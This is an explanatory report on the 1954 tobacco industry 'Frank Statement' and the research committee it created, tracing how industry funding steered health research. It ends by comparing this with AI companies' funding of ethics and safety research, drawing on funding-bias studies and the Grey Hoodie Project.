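# The 1954 "Frank Statement" and tobacco-industry research as a warning about AI labs' safety work

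## What did cigarette makers promise in 1954, and what did they already know?

"A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" was a full-page newspaper advertisement that American tobacco companies published on 4 January 1954. The companies responded to reports linking smoking to lung cancer, promised to put their customers' health first, and announced that they would jointly fund a research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). Historians who later read the industry's files concluded that the committee worked mainly for public relations. The case is now often cited as a warning about companies that fund research into the harm their own products may do, and critics apply it to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

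The Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954) ran in the New York Times and, according to *United States' Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt, Ph.D*, in a total of 448 newspapers in 258 cities. Brandt, a Harvard historian of medicine, was a paid expert witness for the US government in its lawsuit against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers. He drew on the papers of Hill and Knowlton, the New York public-relations firm whose executives wrote the advertisement. The often repeated figure of 43 million readers is less certain. According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a note in an archive of industry documents, it comes from papers in a 1995 Florida lawsuit and estimates the audience the companies aimed at, not the number who read the page.

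Fourteen organisations signed the statement. Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, which reproduces the text, lists nine manufacturers, including American Tobacco, R. J. Reynolds, Philip Morris, Lorillard and Brown & Williamson, and five associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners. Liggett, another large manufacturer, did not sign.

### The evidence that alarmed the companies

Lung cancer was rare at the start of the twentieth century. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reports that annual recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected exhaust fumes, tarred roads, or cigarettes. Within nine months in 1950, five research teams reported that lung cancer in men was associated with cigarette smoking, according to Thun's *When truth is unwelcome*.

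All five had used a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who already have a disease (the cases) with those of similar people without it (the controls). If many more of the cases smoked, smoking is a possible cause. The method is quick because researchers don't have to wait for healthy people to fall ill, but it relies on patients' memories, a fair choice of controls and interviewers who do not influence the answers.

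Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a St Louis surgeon, ran the large American study. Graham smoked heavily and at first doubted that smoking was linked to lung cancer. The study covered 684 patients, of whom interviewers saw 634 in person, according to *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. Among 605 men with the main group of tumours that Wynder and Graham analysed, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51.2% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among male hospital patients of the same ages without lung cancer, 14.6% were non-smokers and 19.1% smoked more than 20 a day.

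Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill studied patients in twenty London hospitals. For each lung-cancer patient, their interviewers also questioned a patient without cancer of the same sex and five-year age group, normally in the same hospital at about the same time. This gave 709 pairs, 649 of them men. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the male controls. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 324 to 1 among the men with lung cancer (647 to 2) and about 23 to 1 among the controls (622 to 27). The ratio of these odds is about 14, which for a rare disease is roughly how many times likelier a smoker is to get it than a non-smoker. Thun gives the same figure and notes that the method for calculating it did not yet exist in 1950. The estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but such a large difference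 is hard to explain by faulty memories.

Risk also rose with the amount smoked. Using assumptions they called speculative, Doll and Hill estimated that people who smoked about 3, 10, 20, 35 and 60 cigarettes a day had 6, 19, 26, 49 and 65 times the risk of non-smokers.

Brandt's testimony wrongly describes Wynder and Graham's controls as non-smokers. That would have made the comparison worthless, since it was meant to show how many people without lung cancer smoked. He also told the court that Doll and Hill hid the diagnosis from their interviewers, but the interviewers generally thought they knew it. Doll and Hill used the interviewers' mistakes to test for bias. The interviewers had wrongly taken 209 patients for lung-cancer cases. If they had been coaxing heavier smoking histories out of people they believed had the disease, the histories of those 209 should have resembled those of the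 true cases. Instead, they resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer.

Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in causing lung cancer, but they acknowledged evidence that did not fit. Inhaling seemed to make no difference to the risk, and lung cancer deaths had risen faster than tobacco consumption. The only carcinogen then known in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticide on the crop.

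Wynder, Graham and their assistant Adele Croninger tried to fill that last gap. They collected tar with a machine that smoked thousands of cigarettes, and painted it on the backs of mice. After an average of 71 weeks of exposure, about half the mice developed tumours, some benign and some cancerous. The paper came out in December 1953. According to Time's *Medicine* report "Beyond Any Doubt", researchers had until then claimed only a correlation, because they knew of no agent in the smoke that could do the damage. But Time quoted Graham as saying, "Our experiments have proved it beyond any doubt."

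That went too far as a claim about people, since the experiment used mouse skin, not human lungs. But there was other evidence. Doll and Hill had doubled their sample by 1952 and found no other explanation for the association between smoking and lung cancer. In September 1953 Joseph Garland, editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, called the association strong enough to count as proof in the everyday sense. Many doctors still disagreed. Most of them smoked, and Doll later recalled a "great reluctance" among cancer researchers to accept the result.

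### Two weeks at the Plaza Hotel

Press coverage, falling sales and falling share prices prompted Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, to call the heads of the other companies together. They met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953. According to Brandt, they had not met as a group since 1939. The companies had been convicted of price fixing, but they now feared the cancer reports more than another antitrust case. Liggett declined to come. John Hill of Hill and Knowlton attended at the companies' invitation.

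The executives wanted a "Tobacco Industry Committee for Public Information" to publicise their side of the health question. Hill thought it would fail because companies that merely repeated that the harm was unproven would look self-interested when the worry was cancer. He advised them to sponsor new research and to put the word "research" in the committee's name. Hahn and three other company heads met again on 15 December and agreed to Hill and Knowlton's programme. The firm's staff held further meetings with people from the industry over the next two weeks, and on 28 December the chief executives approved both the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) and its public announcement, which appeared as an advertisement a week later.

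An early Hill and Knowlton memorandum states, "There is only one problem – confidence, and how to establish it." It describes the job as reassuring the public through a possibly long period "when scientific doubts must remain". The firm also warned the companies against hinting that one brand was less risky than another. Cigarette makers had advertised that way for decades, with slogans about toasted tobacco and throats free of irritation, which implied that there was something to worry about.

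Several scientists had urged the industry to give its research money to the National Research Council, the American Cancer Society or the National Cancer Institute, arguing that the public would believe only an independent inquiry. The companies instead funded research through an organization of their own.

### The text, claim by claim

The advertisement opens with the experiments on mice. The companies grant that doctors "of professional standing" ran them, but say that cancer researchers do not regard the results as conclusive. They then credit four points to "distinguished authorities" whom they do not name. The first is that research indicates many possible causes of lung cancer. This was true, but it is no defence of cigarettes, since a disease can have several causes. The second, that the authorities do not agree on the cause, was also true. The third is that there is "no proof" that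 smoking is one of the causes. Whether that was true depends on the standard of proof, and Garland thought the evidence already met the everyday one.

In their fourth point, the companies wrongly claimed that the statistics "could apply with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life. Doll and Hill had designed their study to examine air pollution as well as smoking. They had matched their patients for age and sex, and found that risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and that smoking had no such link to the other diseases they compared. Another aspect of modern life could have produced the same numbers only if it very closely followed how much a man smoked, and nobody had found one that did.

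After the denials come the commitments, which vary a good deal in how easily an outsider could check them. The companies accept an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". This ranks their priorities but promises no action, and nobody can test it until health and sales conflict. The companies also say, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health". Only private papers could show that they didn't believe this, and in 1954 no outsider had them.

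The next sentence says the companies "always have and always will cooperate closely" with those who safeguard public health. Brandt found no evidence that the industry had investigated the health worries of the 1930s and 1940s. The studies it did pay for tended to serve advertising, as when Philip Morris hired researchers to see whether its smoke was less irritating than that of other brands. Outsiders could check the promise of future cooperation against the companies' later conduct, but only once they knew what information the companies could have shared.

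The firmest undertakings concern the TIRC:

- joint money for research "into all phases of tobacco use and health", on top of what single companies already spent
- a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge of the research
- an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry"

An outsider could check all of these by following the grants and looking up the names. But the companies named no sum or date. The board would "advise the Committee", which initially consisted of the companies and trade associations that had signed. They did not promise to publish what the research found, to disclose what their own laboratories knew, or to change or withdraw a product that turned out to be dangerous. A reader could easily think they had promised an independent inquiry, but the text contains no such promise.

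George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, went further in a speech to tobacco distributors that March. He told them that if the company had any thought or knowledge that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow".

### What the companies' own papers show

Two internal documents predate the advertisement. One is a February 1953 survey of the clinical, biological, chemical and statistical evidence on smoking and cancer by Claude Teague, a research scientist at R. J. Reynolds. He judged that the rise in lung cancer among men was probably due to new or greater contact with something carcinogenic, reported a growing suspicion that tobacco was an important cause, and wrote that clinical studies "tend to confirm" the link with heavy, prolonged smoking. Teague was careful, and he was reviewing other people's findings, not reporting a secret discovery. But the survey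 shows that someone inside the company had read the science and taken it seriously ten months before the Plaza meeting. We can't tell from the survey whether E. A. Darr, the president who signed the advertisement for Reynolds, had read it.

Timothy Hartnett, the president of Brown & Williamson, is a better witness, because he signed the advertisement and soon became the TIRC's first chairman. The advertisement promised to put health before every other consideration. Three weeks before it ran, on 15 December 1953, the day after the first Plaza meeting, Hartnett wrote that cancer research could be "only half an answer". The other half was public relations, which he called "basically a selling tool". He listed "how to handle significantly negative research results, if, as, and when they develop" among the hardest problems ahead. He treated bad results as a real possibility and a problem to be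 managed, though he did not say that cigarettes cause cancer.

The evidence doesn't settle whether the signatories believed, in January 1954, that their products were harmless. Hahn had said so in public the year before, and Weissman's speech implies it, but both men were speaking for companies under attack, so their words prove little either way. Sincere doubt was certainly possible, since Graham and Doll had both begun as doubters and Thun describes a medical profession that found the early studies provocative rather than conclusive. The papers do establish that the companies had serious evidence and misdescribed it. They also show that the companies took up research on the advice of Hill, a publicist who had given up smoking in the 1940s and was looking for something more credible than denial. These findings are damaging even though they don't prove that the signatories lied about what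 they believed.

Much of the evidence people now cite against the Frank Statement came later. The first large studies to follow healthy smokers and non-smokers over time began to report in 1954, after the advertisement appeared. In 1957, a study group set up by the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two federal institutes found the case against cigarettes proved "beyond reasonable doubt".

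The most striking Reynolds papers also date from after the Frank Statement. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at the company, isolated several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons from the smoke of ordinary Camels, including the powerful carcinogen 3,4-benzpyrene. He wrote that the company needed a way to remove such compounds almost completely. By 1959 he had identified about thirty, eight of which caused cancer on mouse skin. Brandt told the court that the industry was documenting these carcinogens "at the same time" as it issued the Frank Statement, but Rodgman's findings came later and don't show what anyone knew in January 1954. They are relevant to the industry's promise to cooperate closely with public-health authorities. Critics of earlier research had objected that nobody had properly isolated the suspect compounds from smoke. Rodgman's internal report of 1956 answered that objection for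 benzpyrene, and by his own account investigators outside the company did not do so until April 1959.

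## How did the industry's research committee serve public relations?

Some scientists urged cigarette makers to give up control of their research money by giving it to independent bodies, which could have funded studies of smoking and published whatever they found. The Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) funded scientists too, and many of them did sound work. The industry had little need to falsify their results, because it influenced who ran the committee, which questions the committee funded and what it told the press.

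### Who ran the committee

According to Brandt, a group of Hill and Knowlton executives and industry scientists chose the first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little. Little was a biologist who had founded a research laboratory and been president of two universities, so he fit the Frank Statement's promise of a scientist of national repute. At the press conference announcing his appointment, he called himself "an ultraconservative about cause and effect relationships". His doubts may well have been sincere. If they were, nobody had to tell him what to say, because the companies had picked a man who already thought the case against cigarettes was unproven.

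People from the industry and its public-relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, filled other senior posts. Timothy Hartnett became chairman after retiring from Brown & Williamson. W. T. Hoyt, the executive director, came from Hill and Knowlton and had no scientific background. In 1955 Hoyt described research and public relations as the committee's two major purposes. He wanted to reach a point where "the public will look to the TIRC for answers rather than to others". The committee had its offices in the Empire State Building, one floor below Hill and Knowlton's, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a page on a University of Bath website.

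Scientists had more say over the grants. A Scientific Advisory Board reviewed the applications, and *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) describes its members as independent. But Brandt found that the industry invited sceptics to join, and that the TIRC gave grants to them and their institutions. Hill and Knowlton's representatives attended board meetings from 1954 to 1964. Members still sometimes resisted. When executives wanted a more aggressive publicity campaign in the mid-1950s, the board strongly opposed taking part.

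Industry lawyers oversaw the committee from the start, mainly because sick smokers might sue. The committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR) in 1964, also paid for "Special Projects" that bypassed peer review and helped the companies with lawsuits, including by preparing witnesses. In 1998 the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper, quoted a letter from a researcher named Lehrer to an industry lawyer named Finnegan. Lehrer sent a revised proposal "reflecting the several suggestions you made" and asked for Finnegan's approval before going to the council. The companies replied to such disclosures that they had naturally needed legal advice in an "adversarial environment". Their need for legal advice doesn't explain why lawyers should shape research that the industry presented as independent.

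### What the grants paid for

In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, according to Tobacco Tactics. Smoking could fall only under the last. He called the approach "pioneer research" and argued that studies focused on cigarettes could delay the search for the basic origins of lung cancer and heart disease. He testified in a 1960 court case that the TIRC had sponsored no epidemiological studies, the kind that had first linked smoking to lung cancer.

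Little often returned to the "constitutional hypothesis", the idea that some inborn trait makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. This was a serious objection, since it would explain the statistics without blaming cigarettes. But if smoking does no harm, and smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers only because more of them have the trait, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If a tenth of non-smokers have it, at least nine-tenths of smokers must have it too.

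In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues argued along these lines, adding that nobody had suggested a hidden cause strong enough to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. An inborn trait also could not easily explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. Research on heredity could still show why some smokers fall ill and others don't, but it was a poor way to find out whether cigarettes were dangerous.

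There was a reasonable case for funding basic biology, because nobody in the 1950s knew how a normal cell becomes cancerous, and the answer would have helped with every kind of cancer. But in 1968 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's chief counsel, described another benefit to the industry. He wrote that as long as the council mainly studied the disease, the companies could argue that it was too early to concentrate on tobacco and that the existing evidence did not justify research more closely related to it.

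Distraction research is sound research on questions that draw attention away from the harm at issue. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025) use the idea in their review of the tobacco record, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, citing *Golden Holocaust* (2011) by Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford. They point out that peer review can't catch it. Reviewers are asked whether a study supports its conclusions, not whether the sponsor should have paid for a different one, so a good study of viruses or heredity may pass easily. Disclosing the sponsor's name doesn't solve this problem either, because disclosures appear only in papers about studies that were done.

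The Council for Tobacco Research (1986), for example, cited more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Its report for that year grouped new papers under eight headings: cancer-related studies, the respiratory system, heart and circulation, neuropharmacology and physiology, pharmacology and biochemistry, immunology and adaptive mechanisms, metabolic studies, and epidemiology. None of the headings mentions smoking or tobacco, though papers on either could have come under several of them. The first abstract in the cancer group is about how cells make platelet-derived growth factor, a protein that stimulates cells to divide. Such work may help explain how tumours grow, but it cannot show whether smokers get more of them.

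Both totals could therefore be correct even if every paper were of this kind. They count money and publications, but the Frank Statement had promised research on tobacco and health. Checking whether the industry kept that promise would require knowing how many projects tested an effect of smoking.

In 1989, Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees about the dangers of cigarettes (*What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards*, 1991). Only one in six said their research had anything to do with understanding the relationship between smoking and health. If the same share applied to the 1986 totals, about 430 papers and $22 million would have concerned the promised subject. This is only a rough illustration, since the survey counted scientists, not papers or dollars, and took place three years after those totals.

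Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of the grantees surveyed "strongly believe" that smoking causes most lung-cancer deaths. The industry replied that it sponsored studies without regard to results. This may well have been true, and it fits the survey, because a sponsor can safely ignore the results of studies that don't test its product.

### "No proof" and "more research"

The committee's public statements changed much less than the evidence did. Hartnett said in 1954 that there was no conclusive proof of a link between smoking and cancer, and Little said in 1969 that there was "no demonstrated causal relationship between smoking and any disease". When new findings appeared, the TIRC typically told reporters that the findings were merely statistical or contained nothing new. It also published *Tobacco and Health*, a periodical for doctors and dentists whose circulation eventually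 passed 500,000.

In November 1959, for example, Surgeon General Leroy Burney published an article naming smoking as the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Hill and Knowlton had learned of its contents beforehand and promptly gave reporters statements from Little and others. Little said that Burney's conclusions relied "almost entirely on past reports" and that experiments did not support them. But according to Brandt, Burney had also reviewed animal experiments and studies of diseased tissue. Press stories on the article included the industry's comments.

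The TIRC treated unanswered questions about how smoking caused cancer as a reason to doubt that it did. Asking for more research was not in itself evasive, since the experts who accepted the case against cigarettes in 1957 also wanted more research on the details. But they thought public-health measures could begin in the meantime. Austin Bradford Hill later wrote that the uncertainty of science does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

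The council was also stricter with unwelcome results than with welcome ones. In 1972 a consulting firm, Earl Newsom and Company, assessed the council's annual reports for the industry. It found that the reports mentioned the limits of animal experiments when the results were bad for tobacco, but not when they were favourable. The assessment also suggests that some of the council's own studies had shown harmful effects of heavy smoking, so its grants did not entirely exclude the subject.

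In 1958 the industry created a second organisation, a trade association called the Tobacco Institute, to make blunter arguments, because open lobbying would have damaged the TIRC's reputation for objectivity. A lawyer for the institute said the arrangement was a way of "keeping Little inviolate and untainted in his ivory tower". The companies' lawyers saw Little as a possible witness and didn't want his public statements to weaken his testimony. The two organisations never divided the work precisely, and Hill and Knowlton helped to run both.

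The grants associated the industry with respected scientists. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (July 1985) notes that the council boasted of having supported the prize-winning immunology research of Baruj Benacerraf, a Nobel laureate. His findings had nothing to do with the safety of cigarettes, but his name made the council look like an ordinary patron of science. In 1996 Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported critics' view that even researchers who kept their independence risked helping the industry claim that scientists still had doubts. Warner found that the advisory board had never publicly opposed the industry's position. Even if its members judged grants conscientiously, they could still lend credibility to claims that most grantees rejected.

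People inside the industry recognised this. In 1963 Yeaman wrote that the TIRC had begun as "a public relations gesture" and still worked as one, "however undefiled" the advisory board and its grants might be. He proposed a new body, "lavishly financed, autonomous, self perpetuating, and uncontrolled", that would study only tobacco and health, with help from the Surgeon General and the medical charities. The companies did not adopt his plan. In 1974 Alexander Spears, Lorillard's research director and later its chief executive, wrote that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for public relations, politics and litigation, not for specific scientific goals.

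Brandt also cites a 1979 Philip Morris memo that listed attempts to "relate human disease to smoking" among subjects to avoid. The memo is weaker evidence about the council than what Yeaman and Spears wrote, because it came from a single company and the lines he quotes do not mention the CTR. Yeaman and Spears were writing privately about programmes that their own companies paid for, and had no obvious reason to make them look worse than they were.

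### The promises against the record

The companies kept the Frank Statement promises that were easiest to check, at least in form. They paid for research jointly, hired a scientist of national repute and appointed an advisory board. It is doubtful that the board's members were "disinterested", because they and their institutions received grants. The companies kept their broader promises less well. They had said they would cooperate closely with public-health authorities, but they prepared rebuttals to the Surgeon General before his article appeared. They had also promised to put health before every other consideration, yet at a congressional hearing in 1994 their executives still said nobody had proved smoking caused cancer.

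The companies also withheld information. In 1955, Little said on television that if researchers found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes, the public would hear of it immediately. But R. J. Reynolds did not release Alan Rodgman's 1956 report on carcinogens in smoke. In 1962, Rodgman asked the company how it could justify withholding data on smoke for fear of losing money if it really believed that smoke did not cause disease.

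### How the committee ended

Outsiders learned most of this decades later. John Hill gave his papers to the Wisconsin Historical Society in the 1960s, but researchers could not use the tobacco files until 1992. When Brandt visited the Tobacco Institute in 1986, an employee told him that its records were closed to outsiders. Lawsuits then forced the companies to hand over their files, and by 2004 more than 40 million pages were online. The European Environment Agency's *Tobacco industry manipulation* notes that this kind of insight into an industry is not available for most corporate sectors.

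Brandt uses the papers to connect the committee's research programme to the publicity plan of December 1953. Proctor uses them to follow the scientists the committee recruited, the work they produced and the results the industry chose to publicise. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), trace similar methods in later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, a 2026 paper, credits them with showing that others adopted the tobacco industry's tactics. Brandt and Proctor have both testified against cigarette companies, so it matters that the industry's own lawyers and scientists reached similar conclusions about the committee.

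In 1998 the companies settled lawsuits brought by US states. The settlement required them to dissolve the CTR, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had cast doubt on the harm from second-hand smoke.

The federal government pursued its own case, in which Brandt testified. The companies' historians argued that the scientific controversy had been real. They had a point about the early years, because many doctors were unconvinced in 1954 and R. A. Fisher, a leading statistician, remained sceptical for years. Brandt accepted that some scientists had genuine doubts, but said the industry had sustained and amplified them after most experts had changed their minds. Fisher and Joseph Berkson, another prominent statistical critic, became paid consultants to the industry.

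The defence is much weaker for the years after 1964. Surgeon General Luther Terry had drawn up a list of about 150 experts to review the evidence. He let the Tobacco Institute and the medical organisations he consulted strike off any name without giving a reason. Anyone who had taken a public position was ineligible. Five of the ten people he appointed smoked, though two of them smoked only an occasional pipe or cigar. Despite the industry's veto over reviewers, their 1964 report, which cited 7,000 articles, concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men.

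Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in 2006. *Tobacco Company Efforts*, a study of industry documents, reports that she found the major cigarette companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise". She called the TIRC "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" for denying the harms of smoking and reassuring the public. (Tobacco Tactics, which quotes the passage, wrongly dates the case to 1998.) She rejected the companies' claim that they had merely taken part in an honest debate. Her description of the TIRC closely follows Brandt's testimony, so it shows that the court accepted his account but does not independently confirm it. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) reports that Kessler also barred the companies from recreating the three dissolved bodies in form or function.

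### Voluntary agreements

Cigarette makers also offered to act in areas other than research so that others would not force them to. In Britain, governments relied for decades on voluntary agreements with the industry. The first, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on packets, such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, after a European directive that the British government had opposed, and at first covered 6% of the packet.

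Gilmore and colleagues cite a 1989 planning document, written for a major British tobacco company, as evidence that the industry knew such agreements didn't work. The companies promoted them anyway because the agreements helped prevent binding rules and gave the industry credibility and access to ministers. The companies also broke the agreements regularly. For instance, after they accepted limits on marketing to children, researchers found that children were still widely exposed to it. One document can't establish what every company intended in every agreement, but the long delay before compulsory warnings is consistent with what the document suggests.

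### Five questions about control

The tobacco record suggests five questions to ask of any company that pays for research into the harm its products may cause. The list is this report's own, not the historians' or the court's.

1. Who pays for the research and appoints the people in charge? The companies could choose a director who shared their doubts, and then leave him alone.
2. Who picks the topics? An honest board can fund good science for decades without testing the product.
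3. Who decides on publication? University scientists published thousands of papers with the council's support while R. J. Reynolds kept its chemist's most damaging results to itself.
4. Who speaks in public about the findings? Little and the publicists told the press that nothing was proven, although most of the grantees surveyed in 1989 thought otherwise.
5. Who outside the companies can see what they know? Until the courts forced the files open, outsiders could read the grantees' papers but could not compare the industry's public statements with its private ones.

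## Does AI-company money steer safety research as tobacco money steered health research?

In 2020, the brothers Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla set out this comparison at length in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), asking whether large technology companies' spending on universities could serve the purposes that tobacco money had served. Mohamed was a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto and a former Google intern, and Moustafa was a graduate student at Harvard Medical School. The paper's title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris covertly looked for European scientists who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke.

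"The Grey Hoodie Project", a paper comparing large technology companies with tobacco companies, identifies four goals of industry funding from the literature on tobacco: to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at universities, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics the industry could use. The paper also describes parallels in the technology industry. Between 2015 and 2019, for example, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least one organiser with a current or recent post at a large technology company. The exception, on AI in finance, featured four heads of AI from big banks.

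### Who had taken company money

For their main evidence, the brothers listed 267 tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched public web pages and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They marked each professor "yes", "no" or "unknown" for this funding. Forty-nine of the 267 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since January 2015.

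The brothers could establish whether 33 of those 49 professors had received company grants. Nineteen had, which is 58% of the 33 and 39% of all 49. If the other 16 had also taken company money, the share of the 49 would be 71%. The brothers then also counted PhD and postdoctoral funding and past jobs, including internships and consulting. By this broader measure, 32 professors had some financial tie, which is 97% of the 33 with known histories and 65% of the 49.

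Some writers, including the brothers themselves, have quoted the larger percentages without their denominators. The brothers wrote that 58% of AI-ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", which doesn't mention the faculty whose funding is unknown and makes a count of funding over whole careers sound current. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, an essay on AI policy, likewise gave the 97% as a share of all ethics faculty at the universities.

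Professors who wrote about ethics were also no more likely to have company grants than AI professors in general. Of the 83 professors working on any kind of AI whose funding the brothers could establish, 48 had received one, also 58%. The companies may simply have been paying for AI expertise, a possibility the brothers raised themselves.

Counting papers gives a much lower figure than counting careers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of leading AI conference papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022. The two results are compatible because a professor who once won a Google award stays on the brothers' list, no matter how many of their later papers other funders pay for.

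All these numbers measure exposure to company money. The brothers did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded professors, so they could not show that the money changed anyone's results. Nor did they claim that the companies meant to influence academics. They argued that money can bias research even if the companies don't intend it to, because applicants adjust their proposals to what a funder is likely to like. Outsiders know what the tobacco companies intended only because lawsuits exposed their files, and no such files exist for AI. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, cites the brothers on conflicts of interest but also argues that there is much to suggest AI companies are "knowingly" misleading the public, which the Grey Hoodie figures can't support.

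Mohamed Abdalla would count as tied under the broader test. Besides the Google internship, he disclosed funding from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

### Objections to the comparison

The paper had a mixed reception. Williams (2021), in *The paper has been very divisive*, reports that academics at one conference rejected it as "conspiratorial". The brothers admitted choosing tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues had struggled to see how funding could sway them. The comparison may have won attention, but disgust at cigarette makers isn't evidence about whether Google's funding sways researchers.

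Some early readers said that peer review would catch any bias. The brothers replied that medicine had peer review too, and that public-health researchers never thought it was enough to counter the influence of tobacco money.

Researchers also often cannot study AI systems without the companies' help. The brothers accepted this and proposed laws requiring companies to give unaffiliated academics access. How much help a study needs depends on its subject. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that access to models cost about $70, paid from a Swiss public grant, and that AI companies provided no support. That is enough to test how a model answers questions, but studying what millions of users asked and what happened to them requires records that only the companies hold.

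The brothers also granted that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies, have probably done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is easier to identify than damage done by an algorithm. So a university that cuts all ties with AI companies may lose useful collaborations, whereas one that refuses tobacco money loses little of value to the public. But research on a product's dangers can be biased even when the product is beneficial. The brothers suggested that researchers publicly disclose all their funding and that universities house AI ethics outside computer science departments, so that company money would not reach it. Mohamed Abdalla later proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities, though he doubted that anyone would create it.

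### How funding can bias honest research

The funding effect is the tendency of research paid for by an interested party to reach conclusions that suit that party. Barnes and Bero (1998) provide an unusually clear measurement of it for tobacco in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*. They collected 106 reviews on second-hand smoke published between 1980 and 1995. Two trained assessors, who did not know who had written the reviews, graded their quality. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that second-hand smoke was not harmful, and authors with tobacco-industry ties had written 29 of them.

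Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it had passed peer review. Only industry affiliation predicted the conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were about 88 times as high for affiliated authors as for other authors. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is large. Whether a review had passed peer review did not predict its conclusion, which supports the Abdallas' doubts about peer review.

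A link between funding and conclusions does not show whether money changed researchers' minds or went to people who already had doubts, but either can distort what the public reads. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, call the second route "industrial selection". Suppose 20 of 100 scientists favour a method that rarely detects harm, and each scientist publishes one paper a year. If a company funds only those 20 and they double their output, their share of the papers rises from a fifth to a third, even though nobody has changed a result or an opinion. Funded scientists may then become editors and reviewers, and younger researchers may copy their methods.

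A company that owns the data can also keep a damaging internal study private, publish only its successful attempts to reduce harm, or choose a design that is unlikely to detect harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from research on Facebook and the 2020 US election, which Meta, Facebook's owner, ran with academics. People who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if leaving had no effect, was 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05. After a correction for the many outcomes tested, it rose to 0.076, and the researchers did not count the effect as significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's studies of its platform's benefits had used looser standards, including a threshold of 0.1 in one case.

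Companies can also steer attention away from their product and toward its users. Technology firms have funded or assisted many studies of labels and prompts that discourage people from sharing falsehoods. Researchers have had much less access to the algorithms that decide what people see. Each of these studies may be sound, as much of the tobacco committee's biology was.

Most of these examples come from social media, where researchers have also measured industry ties most thoroughly. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. About half had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that the journals' rules required disclosing. Only a fifth of the articles mentioned such a tie anywhere. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests,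 42% had such a tie.

A third of editors also had at least one of these ties. Industry-linked articles were over-represented in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on how platforms work, while the other three topics showed no clear skew either way. This pattern is consistent with a shift of attention towards users, but it could also arise because companies hold the data needed for only some studies. The same team found that public records captured only 14% of the years in which editors' own CVs listed company funding, which suggests that some of the Abdallas' "no" answers may have been wrong.

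Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count for AI safety papers, or a study like Barnes and Bero's that compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent work on the same AI risk. Better disclosure would make both easier. The $70 study includes a completed disclosure checklist covering grants, free computing, access to models, past employment, shares and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models.

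### Demands for more evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if companies influence which evidence exists, requiring governments to wait for evidence gives those companies some control over when governments act. The paper was responding to politicians and academics who had opposed AI legislation, saying its supporters relied on hypothetical harms. For instance, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a state AI safety bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

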